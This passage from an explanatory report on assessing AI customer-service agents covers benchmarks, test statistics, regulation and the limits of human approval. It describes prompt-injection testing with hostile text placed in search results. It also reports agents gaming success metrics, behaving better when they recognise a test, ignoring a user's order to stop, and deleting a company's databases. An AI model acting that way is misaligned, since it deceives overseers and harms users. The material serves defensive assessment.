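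The simulated customer can also cause failures. OpenRouter has seen it end conversations early, reveal its hidden instructions and keep an agent stuck in a loop. When Yano and colleagues had a model classify the 63 failures of GLM-5.2 on the Japanese retail tasks, it attributed 36 to the simulated customer and 23 to the agent. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and real users on 165 tau-bench tasks. The retailer should also have some employees play customers, including angry and confused ones.

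Small differences in score between models mean little. On OpenRouter's airline leaderboard, 39 entries are within five points of the top score, and each of the 50 tasks is worth two points. The same model's score can also vary with the company that hosts it and the language of the tasks. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 92.7% on the telecom tasks in English but 64.6% in Japanese.

Public tasks may also have leaked into a model's training data or an agent's instructions. A Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because a file of worked examples contained some of the test tasks. The retailer can use public scores to choose which models to try, but it needs private tasks based on its own policy to decide whether to launch.

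### Confidentiality

CRMArena-Pro directly tests whether an agent keeps secrets, which the tau-bench scores do not show. It has 4,280 tasks in 19 kinds of business activity, according to The Decoder's *Salesforce's CRM benchmark finds AI agents struggle in real-world business scenarios*. Leading models of 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed only 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message and 35% when they had to ask questions. In nine of 20 cases that Salesforce examined, the agents did not get all the information they needed.

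Huang et al. (2026), in *CRMArena-Pro*, found that without being told, agents had almost no awareness that some data was off limits. It helped to give them a written instruction, which in the paper's earlier version (2025) tells agents to refuse requests for other customers' details, internal operating data and confidential company knowledge. But agents given such an instruction often did worse at their ordinary tasks.

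Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with the models of late 2026. Those models complete more customer-service tasks, but that is weak evidence about confidentiality, because an agent can get better at finding data without getting better at withholding it. The retailer should run its own version and report the two results together, since a higher refusal rate could mean that the agent has become less useful. The lookup tool described earlier, which is restricted to the logged-in customer's orders, protects other customers' details whatever the test shows.

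### What a clean result proves

Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 tests that resemble its real conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, 50,000 monthly conversations would include about 150 failures.

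If an agent passes a large number of tests, n, without failing, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. To show that the agent fails fewer than five times a month, a rate of 0.01%, the retailer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. One failure in those 30,000 tests would raise the limit to about eight failures a month.

Running that many tests is affordable. OpenRouter records an average cost of $0.39 per airline task for GPT-5.1, so 30,000 would cost about $11,700. Writing them is harder. The calculation requires 30,000 separate tests drawn from what customers really ask, while running 100 scenarios 300 times each shows only how consistently the agent handles those 100. The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, 1,000 clean tests are consistent with up to about 187 failures a month instead of 150.

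A representative sample also contains few of the most dangerous requests. If one conversation in a hundred involves an email change, 1,000 tests will include about ten. Even if the agent handles all ten correctly, its failure rate on email changes could still be as high as 26%, or 130 mishandled changes a month. The retailer should therefore test high-risk actions separately. If the agent passed 1,000 tests of email changes alone, the upper limit would fall to between one and two mishandled changes a month.

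A hard control treats the same input the same way every time, so a few well-chosen tests can show more than thousands of random ones. To check the $200 cap in the payment code, a tester can request $200.00 and $200.01, then try a negative amount and another currency.

None of these limits applies to attackers, because the calculation assumes that future conversations resemble the tests. An attacker looks for the rare message that makes the agent fail and then sends it repeatedly, so an agent that fails once in a million ordinary conversations could fail every time for someone who has found the right wording. For attacks, the injection success rates described earlier are more relevant, as are the hard controls that hold when an injection succeeds.

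### Testing the parts

When an attack on a complete agent fails, the tester may not know why. A poisoned document might have had no effect because the model resisted it, or because the search tool never retrieved it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to distinguish between these causes, which NVIDIA and the security company Lakera tried on an NVIDIA research assistant. The assistant searches documents and the web, summarizes what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

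The testers inserted hostile text into the search results, as if the search had retrieved it. They measured its effect at three later points, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the attack achieved its aim). They used 22 attack scenarios with 21 versions of each and ran every version five times, for 2,310 runs in all.

The steps after the first summary gave some protection against attacks hidden in search results, but none against harmful requests typed by the user. The average risk score for the hidden attacks fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, while the score for typed requests went from 0.42 to 0.44. (Ghosh and colleagues say the two later steps reduced the risk from hidden attacks by 68% and 65%, but their scores fit only if those are the shares that remained, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.)

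Adding an instruction to leave out irrelevant links and text roughly halved the risk in the four scenarios where the testers tried it, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each scenario.

The scores are approximate because a language model judged most of the results. It agreed exactly with people on 76.8% of a sample of 99, and most disagreements were small. It was somewhat more likely to underrate an attack than to overrate it. The assistant could only read and write reports, so the study provides little evidence about agents that move money. The testers also skipped the search step and assumed that the hostile text had already reached the assistant, so the scores don't measure how often it would.

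The retailer could use the same method by placing an instruction in the delivery note that the order lookup returns. It would then check whether the model changes its plan, whether it calls the refund tool and whether the payment code refuses. If only the payment code stopped the attack, the retailer would have no other working safeguard against it, and a bug in that code would be serious.

### Agents that cheat

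An agent may also pass a test by cheating, or getting credit for work it has not properly done. If the retailer counts closed conversations as successes and lets the agent close them, the agent can raise its score by closing conversations without solving the customer's problem. The retailer should measure success with something the agent cannot change, such as whether the customer writes again within a week.

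If a model cheated in 1% of runs across 25 scenarios in a published test, the retailer couldn't treat that figure as a forecast for its own agent, because the average doesn't show where the cheating happened. With the same number of runs per scenario, the model could have cheated in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The rate also depends heavily on whether an agent has something to gain by cheating and a way to gain it. Still, a large gap between two models' rates would be a good reason to test the worse one more thoroughly.

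Cheating might also spread between agents that read one another's work. Suppose one agent closes a difficult ticket without solving the problem, and a second agent later reads that ticket as an example of how to handle similar ones. The second agent might do the same, even if it never cheated when tested alone.

A company whose agents work together should therefore test them both separately and together, and the joint tests should include an agent that visibly cuts corners. A single agent might also start cutting corners after reading saved notes that show how an earlier conversation was closed without a solution.

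A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. Invented names, perfect spelling and a payment service that never fails could reveal that a conversation is a test. The retailer can make its tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations, with the personal details replaced. It can also compare test results with live ones. If the payment code blocks one refund in 10,000 test conversations and one in 500 live ones, the tests were unrealistic, whether or not the model recognized them. Hard controls have the advantage of working the same way in tests and in live use.

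### Gradual launch

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because no company can foresee every risk. The retailer could start by having the agent draft replies for employees to send. This would show how often employees change a draft, but not how customers respond to an agent that answers within seconds at midnight. The retailer could then increase the agent's share of conversations in steps. If a month passes without a serious failure, someone who reads every conversation, at two minutes each, could learn the following.

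| Share of conversations | Number a month | Reading time | Failures still possible at full volume (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 17 hours | 300 a month |
| 10% | 5,000 | 167 hours | 30 a month |
| 100% | 50,000 | 1,667 hours | 3 a month |

The first step can reveal common problems but cannot rule out rare ones. The second step takes about one full-time employee for a month. At full volume the retailer could read only a sample, and a sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures would again be consistent with as many as 150 failures a month.

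The retailer should choose the conversations for each step at random. If it starts with easy questions, good results won't show how the agent handles difficult ones. The retailer should also decide beforehand what would make it stop, such as one disclosure of another customer's data or a refund error rate above 1%, because a team that has announced a launch date will find reasons to continue. It also needs a tested way to send all conversations back to employees.

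Once the agent is live, a few measures can reveal trouble between audits. A refund that the payment code blocks is a near miss, so a rise in blocked refunds deserves attention even though no money was lost. A fall in handovers could mean that the agent is solving more problems or that it has stopped recognizing disputes, and someone has to read some of the conversations to find out which. Where employees approve actions, someone who approves a $200 refund in two seconds has probably not read the request. IMDA suggests tracking how long employees take to approve actions as well as how often they refuse.

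### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to the version the company tested. IMDA warns that small changes can have large effects, especially in complex systems. The retailer therefore needs a rule for which tests to repeat after a change.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any behavior may shift, including how eagerly the agent acts | Everything, including the attacks |
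| Prompt | A new rule conflicts with an old one, or makes the agent refuse too much | Policy, refusal and handover tests, with their legitimate twins |
| Tool | The model picks the wrong tool, or the tool returns new untrusted text | Tool-use tests, and attacks placed in the tool's output |
| Permission | An old mistake can now do more damage | Forbidden actions and the hard controls around them |

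Permission changes are the easiest to overlook because the agent's answers may stay the same. If the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $500, every earlier test of task success will still pass, but an attack that used to cost the retailer $200 will now cost it $500.

The retailer should run the old and new versions on the same tasks, several times each, and look at the tasks whose results changed. The average score can stay the same even when the new version has become seriously worse at one kind of task, for example if it now passes ten more tasks about delivery dates but fails ten more about disputes. The retailer should also turn every failure it finds in live use into a new test, so that a later change cannot bring the failure back unnoticed.

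The vendor of bought software may change the model without telling anyone. The retailer can ask for a fixed model version and for notice of any change. It can also run the same 200 tests every night, for about $78 a night if each test costs as much as OpenRouter's. If an agent normally passes 95% of them, its pass rate will vary by a percentage point or two from night to night. If the rate drops to 85%, something has changed, and the retailer can ask the vendor what.

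## Which laws and regulators require an assessment?

Few laws require a company to assess a system just because it is an AI agent. The duties usually depend on the personal data the agent handles or the decisions it influences, so the same agent may need a formal assessment in one place and only a notice in another. The main binding duties in the EU, California and Colorado follow.

| Duty | Trigger | Who must act | What the document or notice must contain | Date |
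|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection impact assessment | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people | The company that decides why and how to use the data | The processing and its purpose, why it is necessary, the risks and the safeguards | In force since May 2018 |
| California privacy risk assessment | Listed activities, such as selling personal data or automating major decisions | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | The purpose, data, benefits, possible harms and safeguards, and who approved it | January 1, 2026; end of 2027 for older activities |
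| EU AI Act fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Public bodies and some private deployers | How and how often the company uses the system, who could suffer harm, human oversight and how to complain | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act chatbot disclosure | An AI system that talks directly to people | The provider, including a company that builds its own chatbot | A clear notice, at the latest in the first interaction | August 2, 2026 |
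| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tools that materially influence major decisions about consumers | Developers and deployers | Notices, records and a route to human review | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |

Most of what financial regulators and standards bodies have published about agents is advice. A company does not break the law just by departing from it, but an examiner may still ask about it.

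### Impact assessments under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the assessment before the processing of personal data starts. For a support agent, the deployer is responsible for it, even if a vendor runs the software. European data protection authorities list nine signs of high risk, including new technology, large-scale processing and data about vulnerable people, and they usually expect an assessment when two are present. An agent that reads thousands of customers' orders probably has at least two.

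If a high risk remains after safeguards, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead. A company that skips a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The company must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for instance because the agent gains a new tool.

The GDPR separately restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Refusing a $40 refund would rarely qualify. People can generally ask for a human to review a decision that does.

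The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including a single EU list of activities that need an assessment. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that these changes were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

### California's privacy rules

California's regulator removed the words "artificial intelligence" from its draft rules, but Goodwin's *California's New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) notes that the final version still affects AI heavily. A business must assess any processing that presents a "significant risk" to privacy. Under the rules, this includes selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive information and using automated technology for a "significant decision" about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care.

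The business must complete the assessment before it starts a new activity, review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. By April 1, 2028, it must send the state a summary and an attestation that it did the required work, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Some businesses also need yearly cybersecurity audits. The first deadline is April 1 of 2028, 2029 or 2030, and the largest businesses have the earliest one.

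From January 1, 2027, businesses that automate significant decisions must also notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and usually offer a way to opt out. These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Human review takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

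### Which agents are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most customer-service agents are not high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies systems by their intended use. A bank's agent can explain loan terms without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it assesses whether the customer is creditworthy. A recruitment chatbot that filters applicants is also high-risk. An agent that helps run a power or water network can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

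The act treats a phone agent as high-risk if it infers callers' emotions from their voices. Inferring emotions from typed words does not make an agent high-risk, because the act's definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data such as voices and faces. Since February 2025, the act has generally banned phone agents that also track the emotions of the company's own call-center staff.

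The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The deployer must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

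Private companies must carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment only if they provide public services, assess creditworthiness, or assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance. They must send the results to the national authority. The amendments let them reuse relevant parts of a GDPR assessment.

A high-risk system already in use before the new date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption is unreliable for an agent, because a new model or tool might well count as a significant change. Every deployer, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The amendments softened this duty, so deployers do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

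### Telling customers that they are talking to AI

The disclosure duty was not postponed. It applies to the provider, and under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider. If a company buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is responsible for the disclosure, but a buyer that modifies the system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

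The act makes an exception where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. According to El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026), it does not cover a customer-service chatbot whose answers could pass for a person's. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough to disclose the use of AI. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* explains that agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting.

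According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, phone calls should start with a spoken notice, and longer calls should include reminders. No notice is needed if the AI only helps an employee who gives the final answer. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. A company with its own chatbot should ask its model supplier whether the supplier's marking covers chat replies.

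### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act will never take effect, though guides written before May 2026 may still describe it. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, about six weeks before the Act was due to start, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* explains that the new law concentrates on notice, record-keeping and human review, whereas the 2024 Act would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk-management programs and complete impact assessments.

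Enforcement may not begin on January 1. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, and LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state has finished writing its rules. Companies that make decisions about Coloradans' loans or jobs should still prepare for the January date, because the suspension does not repeal their duties.

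### Banks and brokerages

In the United States, the best-known guidance on bank models no longer helps much with agents. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026), its version of the joint April guidance described earlier, replaced SR 11-7, which had been in use since 2011. *SR 26-2* excludes generative and agentic AI, and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even for the models it covers, the OCC states that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

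A bank should assess its agents despite the exclusion. If an agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model, SR 26-2 still covers that model, but the bank needs another way to assess the agent. Laws on lending, payments, money laundering and consumer protection also apply to whatever the agent does.

The OCC's November framework gives a better idea of what examiners may ask. *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes its four illustrative tiers of use. An autonomous payment agent is in the top tier, "critical". Unprompted messages from an agent to customers are in the second, "high", and summaries of internal documents for credit memos are in the third. Activity outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A bank therefore needs a written purpose for each agent and logs to check the agent's activity against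 that purpose.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners can issue a formal criticism, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that creates enough financial risk. But Reuters reported, in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), that the three federal bank regulators are already asking what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down.

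FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, warns in its 2026 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms monitor agents' access and record their actions. The report adds no rules, but FINRA's existing rules on supervising staff and communicating with customers apply whatever technology a firm uses.

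In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines that would cover all financial institutions and expressly include AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, and match its controls to the rating. Guidelines of this kind do not carry fines, but the regulator can consider a failure to follow them when it judges how risky an institution is.

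### When an AI vendor counts as an eavesdropper

American wiretap laws do not require an assessment, but using a vendor without assessing it can be very expensive under them. California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone's consent before a third party listens in on a conversation or anyone records a confidential one. When a vendor's AI handles a company's calls, a court has to decide whether the vendor is a third party or just the company's tool.

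In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, Eliza Taylor called Domino's to order a pizza and reached an AI assistant run by ConverseNow. She alleges that ConverseNow intercepted and recorded the call without her consent. In August 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The judge asked whether the vendor was capable of using the conversation for its own benefit. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) contrasts this approach with treating a vendor as an extension of its client. The ruling did not decide whether ConverseNow broke the law.

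Other courts have ruled for companies. A San Francisco court found Dialpad immune as a telephone company with AI built into its service, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law*, a page by Keker, Van Nest & Peters, the firm that won the case. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled for Papa John's and its call-center contractor. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) reports that the decision, in a dispute over internet calls, narrowed a section of the act on recording phone calls. Taylor's claims rest on two other sections.

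Federal law is more lenient. In January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed a claim about AI analysis of calls to a dentist's office because the analysis fell within an exception for the ordinary course of business (Covington, *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation*, 2026). The complaint relied only on federal law, so the ruling gives little protection against a claim under California's act (Holland & Knight, 2026).

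California's act allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. If a tenth of a company's 50,000 monthly conversations involved Californians and each was a violation, the theoretical total would be $25 million a month. Settlements are usually far smaller, but giving notice before the conversation begins reduces the risk and costs almost nothing. The contractual ban on training described earlier also helps, but technically preventing the vendor from using the conversations for itself is better.

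### Voluntary standards

NIST, ISO and OWASP have published the best-known voluntary documents. Each helps with a different part of an assessment.

| Document | What it adds | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | A process with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | Which tests to run and how much risk to accept |
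| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system that an outside auditor can certify, including regular risk and impact assessments | Whether a particular agent is safe |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A list of ten security risks, useful when planning attack tests | Wrong answers, unfair treatment and legal duties |

NIST published its framework in 2023, before companies used agents widely. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on agent standards, asked for comments on agent security and published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and obtain authorization. The concept paper is the most relevant of these to an assessor because it covers the same problem as the inventory's identity row, but it only proposes work and sets no requirements.

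OWASP's list covers several of the incidents described earlier. EchoLeak falls under "agent goal hijack", the Instagram takeovers under "identity and privilege abuse", and the Drift breach under the entry on supply chains. But a company that used only this list could miss failures that involve no attacker, such as the wrong answer given by Air Canada's chatbot.

None of these documents replaces a legal duty. The EU gives legal weight to standards it has formally adopted for the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. Colorado's 2024 law would have let companies cite NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defense, but the law that replaced it does not, according to the compliance vendor GLACIS (2026). Texas still offers a limited defense to companies that follow NIST's guidance and find a violation through their own review.

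### The retailer's agent in Germany and California

Suppose the online retailer offers its support agent, which it built on another company's model, to customers in Germany and California.

| Question | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Is a written assessment necessary? | Yes. The German authorities' list of activities that require one includes customer support by AI | Not for refunds alone. Yes if the retailer sells or shares the data, or the agent processes sensitive information |
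| Is the agent high-risk under AI law? | No | California's privacy rules have no such category, and a refund is not a significant decision |
| Must customers know that it is AI? | Yes, from the first message, with the retailer's name | State law bans bots that deceive people about being bots in order to make a sale |
| What about the model's supplier? | The retailer needs a data-processing contract with it | The retailer needs a notice before the chat starts and limits on the supplier's own use of the text |
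| What if the agent answers the phone? | Recording a call without permission can be a crime | Recording a confidential call requires everyone's consent |

The retailer can use one notice in both places, such as "You are chatting with an AI system that acts for our shop. Our technology supplier processes and stores this chat." The notice should appear before the customer can type, because a wiretap claim could cover even the first message.

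The retailer can also use one assessment for both places if it writes the assessment for Germany and adds the benefits and the approver's name, which California requires. Most of the content already exists. The inventory entry describes the processing, the taint-tracing table lists several of the risks and their safeguards, and the test results are evidence that the safeguards work. The retailer still has to explain why the agent needs each type of data.

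These answers would change if the retailer let the agent approve customers for installment plans. Assessing their creditworthiness would make the agent high-risk under the AI Act, which would require a fundamental rights impact assessment from December 2027. California's definition of financial services explicitly includes installment plans, so the retailer would need a risk assessment there before launch. From January 2027, it would also have to give Californians a notice, an explanation on request and usually a way to opt out. German customers could ask for a person to review a refusal. Developers might see this change as just adding another tool, so the inventory should require a legal check whenever the agent starts making a new kind of decision.

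## When is the remaining risk low enough to deploy?

Official advice conflicts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Singapore's IMDA accepts sensitive uses if the company limits what the agent can do, keeps people accountable and finds the remaining risk tolerable. The online retailer's support agent reads customers' addresses and pays refunds, so it would fail the Five Eyes standard but could meet IMDA's.

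The Five Eyes agencies advise caution mainly because nobody can yet measure the risk well. Security tools and standards for agents are immature. Small changes in wording can change test results, and an agent may behave differently during testing. The agencies conclude that, until methods improve, companies should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should prioritize reversibility and containment over efficiency.

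IMDA also considers agents unpredictable, but its solution is to restrict them. Bank of Singapore, for example, uses agents to read clients' tax filings and draft memos on where their wealth came from. The documents are highly sensitive, but the agents only extract information, draft and check, and employees make every decision. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside secure hardware that the agent cannot read, so the agent cannot leak them.

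The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA disagree less than they seem to, since the agencies let companies expand an agent's access in phases and IMDA advises against using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in its default form for sensitive data or payments. They still disagree about whether strict limits can make a sensitive task low-risk. The published evidence does not settle this, because the agencies rely largely on hypothetical scenarios, and the companies in IMDA's case studies describe their own controls, usually without giving failure rates.

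The most useful evidence would compare incident rates for restricted agents and employees doing the same sensitive work. Several years of low losses at companies with audited controls would support the position of Singapore's IMDA. Outside testers repeatedly getting past coded limits, or reviewers repeatedly approving harmful actions, would support the Five Eyes agencies' position. Until such evidence exists, a reasonable compromise is to follow IMDA where a hard control limits the damage, and the Five Eyes agencies where the only protection is an instruction or a person's approval.

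### How much credit each safeguard deserves

Residual risk depends on how much credit the assessor gives each safeguard, and with enough credit any agent looks safe.

| Safeguard | Credit | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a permission | Nearly full, for the action it removes | No other tool or agent offers a way to do the same thing |
| A check or spending limit in code | High | The code uses the company's own records, and a limit covers totals as well as single actions |
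| The ability to undo | High for changes the company can reverse; none for leaked data | Someone has recently restored a backup that the agent cannot delete |
| Human approval | The share of bad actions that reviewers stop in tests | Reviewers have enough time and information to refuse |
| Monitoring | Only for harm that would happen after someone responds | A named person receives the alarm and can stop the agent |
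| Written instructions | Little for ordinary mistakes; none against an attacker | The company could bear the loss if the agent ignored them |

Hard controls get more credit for reducing risk than instructions do because they don't depend on the model. Whatever misleads the model about a refund may also make it disregard an instruction about refunds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

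Good instructions prevent some ordinary mistakes, but the agent's test results already include that benefit. An assessor who starts from those results should not lower the risk estimate again because of the instructions.

Monitoring an agent and undoing its actions can both fail when it acts quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to respond to an alarm. The agent used an access token with too many permissions, so a token with fewer permissions could have prevented the deletion.

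### How much does human approval catch?

Companies often rely on human approval for their riskiest actions, but recent studies suggest it catches much less than they might expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To test reviewers directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

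Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do less harm than it would to a developer's live database. Reviewers at a careful company may well do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The experiment also shows why an assessor cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two safeguards. The automated check missed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught only six. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

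People without a software background also allow many actions that users didn't ask for. Yan had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The participants who reviewed each action individually allowed 40% of these extra actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the extra actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Excluding that call, the group allowed about 32% of the extra actions. A third of the group let the agent read private messages.

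Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They saw fewer approval requests than people who reviewed every action individually, so fatigue is probably not the only reason people approve unrequested actions.

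Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Expertise gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

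### Making approval more useful

An approval request should show what an action will do, because reviewers cannot judge a command they do not understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For the retailer, "Approve refund #48213?" is a poor request. A better one would show the customer's reason, the amount, any earlier refunds and the rule the agent applied.

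Asking people for approval less often may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled reviewers who tire and found that safety peaked when the agent referred only some actions to them. This result was calculated rather than tested on people, so companies can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

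Some products already ask for approval only before important actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. The same document warns that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

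IMDA suggests tracking rejection rates and review times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are useful warnings but hard to interpret on their own. For example, the retailer's reviewers might overrule 1% of refunds. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the reviewers may be catching every mistake, but if 5% are wrong, they are missing at least four-fifths of them.

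The retailer can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers believable but wrong proposals and blocking any they approve before it takes effect. If the retailer's reviewers stop 45 of 50 planted refunds, it can estimate that approval prevents about 90% of similar mistakes, although the true rate could be as low as 80% (95% confidence). If reviewers approve nearly everything, the assessor should rate the agent's autonomy as though nobody were approving its actions.

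### What the retailer can accept

The retailer's 1,000 clean tests are consistent with as many as 150 failures a month. If each failure cost the full $200 refund, the loss would be $30,000 a month. Lowering the refund limit to $50 would reduce it to $7,500.

Ordinary mistakes will probably cost less than this, because many failures would not involve a refund and the average refund is only $40. An attacker could cause more than 150 failures, so the retailer also needs the hourly limit on total refunds. If a fifth of the 1,000 monthly refunds exceed the $50 limit, employees have to review 200 requests, which takes about 17 hours a month at five minutes each. That is a small amount of work to remove up to $22,500 of possible losses.

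Employees would need more than 8,000 hours a month to handle the agent's conversations at ten minutes each. Losing $7,500 to mistaken refunds is easy to accept in exchange for saving that time.

The harm from account takeovers has no such limit. Someone who controls the email address on a customer's account may be able to reset the password, read years of orders and spend any stored credit, and the method may work on thousands of accounts, as it did at Instagram. A lower failure rate would not make this acceptable, because an attacker can repeat any request that works. The retailer should therefore apply the hard checks described earlier to email changes or, more simply, remove the tool.

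The retailer's calculation also leaves out harm to customers. If the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the retailer keeps $40 it owes the customer. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore make its agent stricter and conclude that the risk had fallen. The retailer should set a separate limit for wrongful refusals, perhaps one in 1,000 valid requests, and give customers an easy way to appeal.

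### Estimating losses with FAIR

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing risk in money. Its basic formula is

expected yearly loss = loss events per year × average loss per event.

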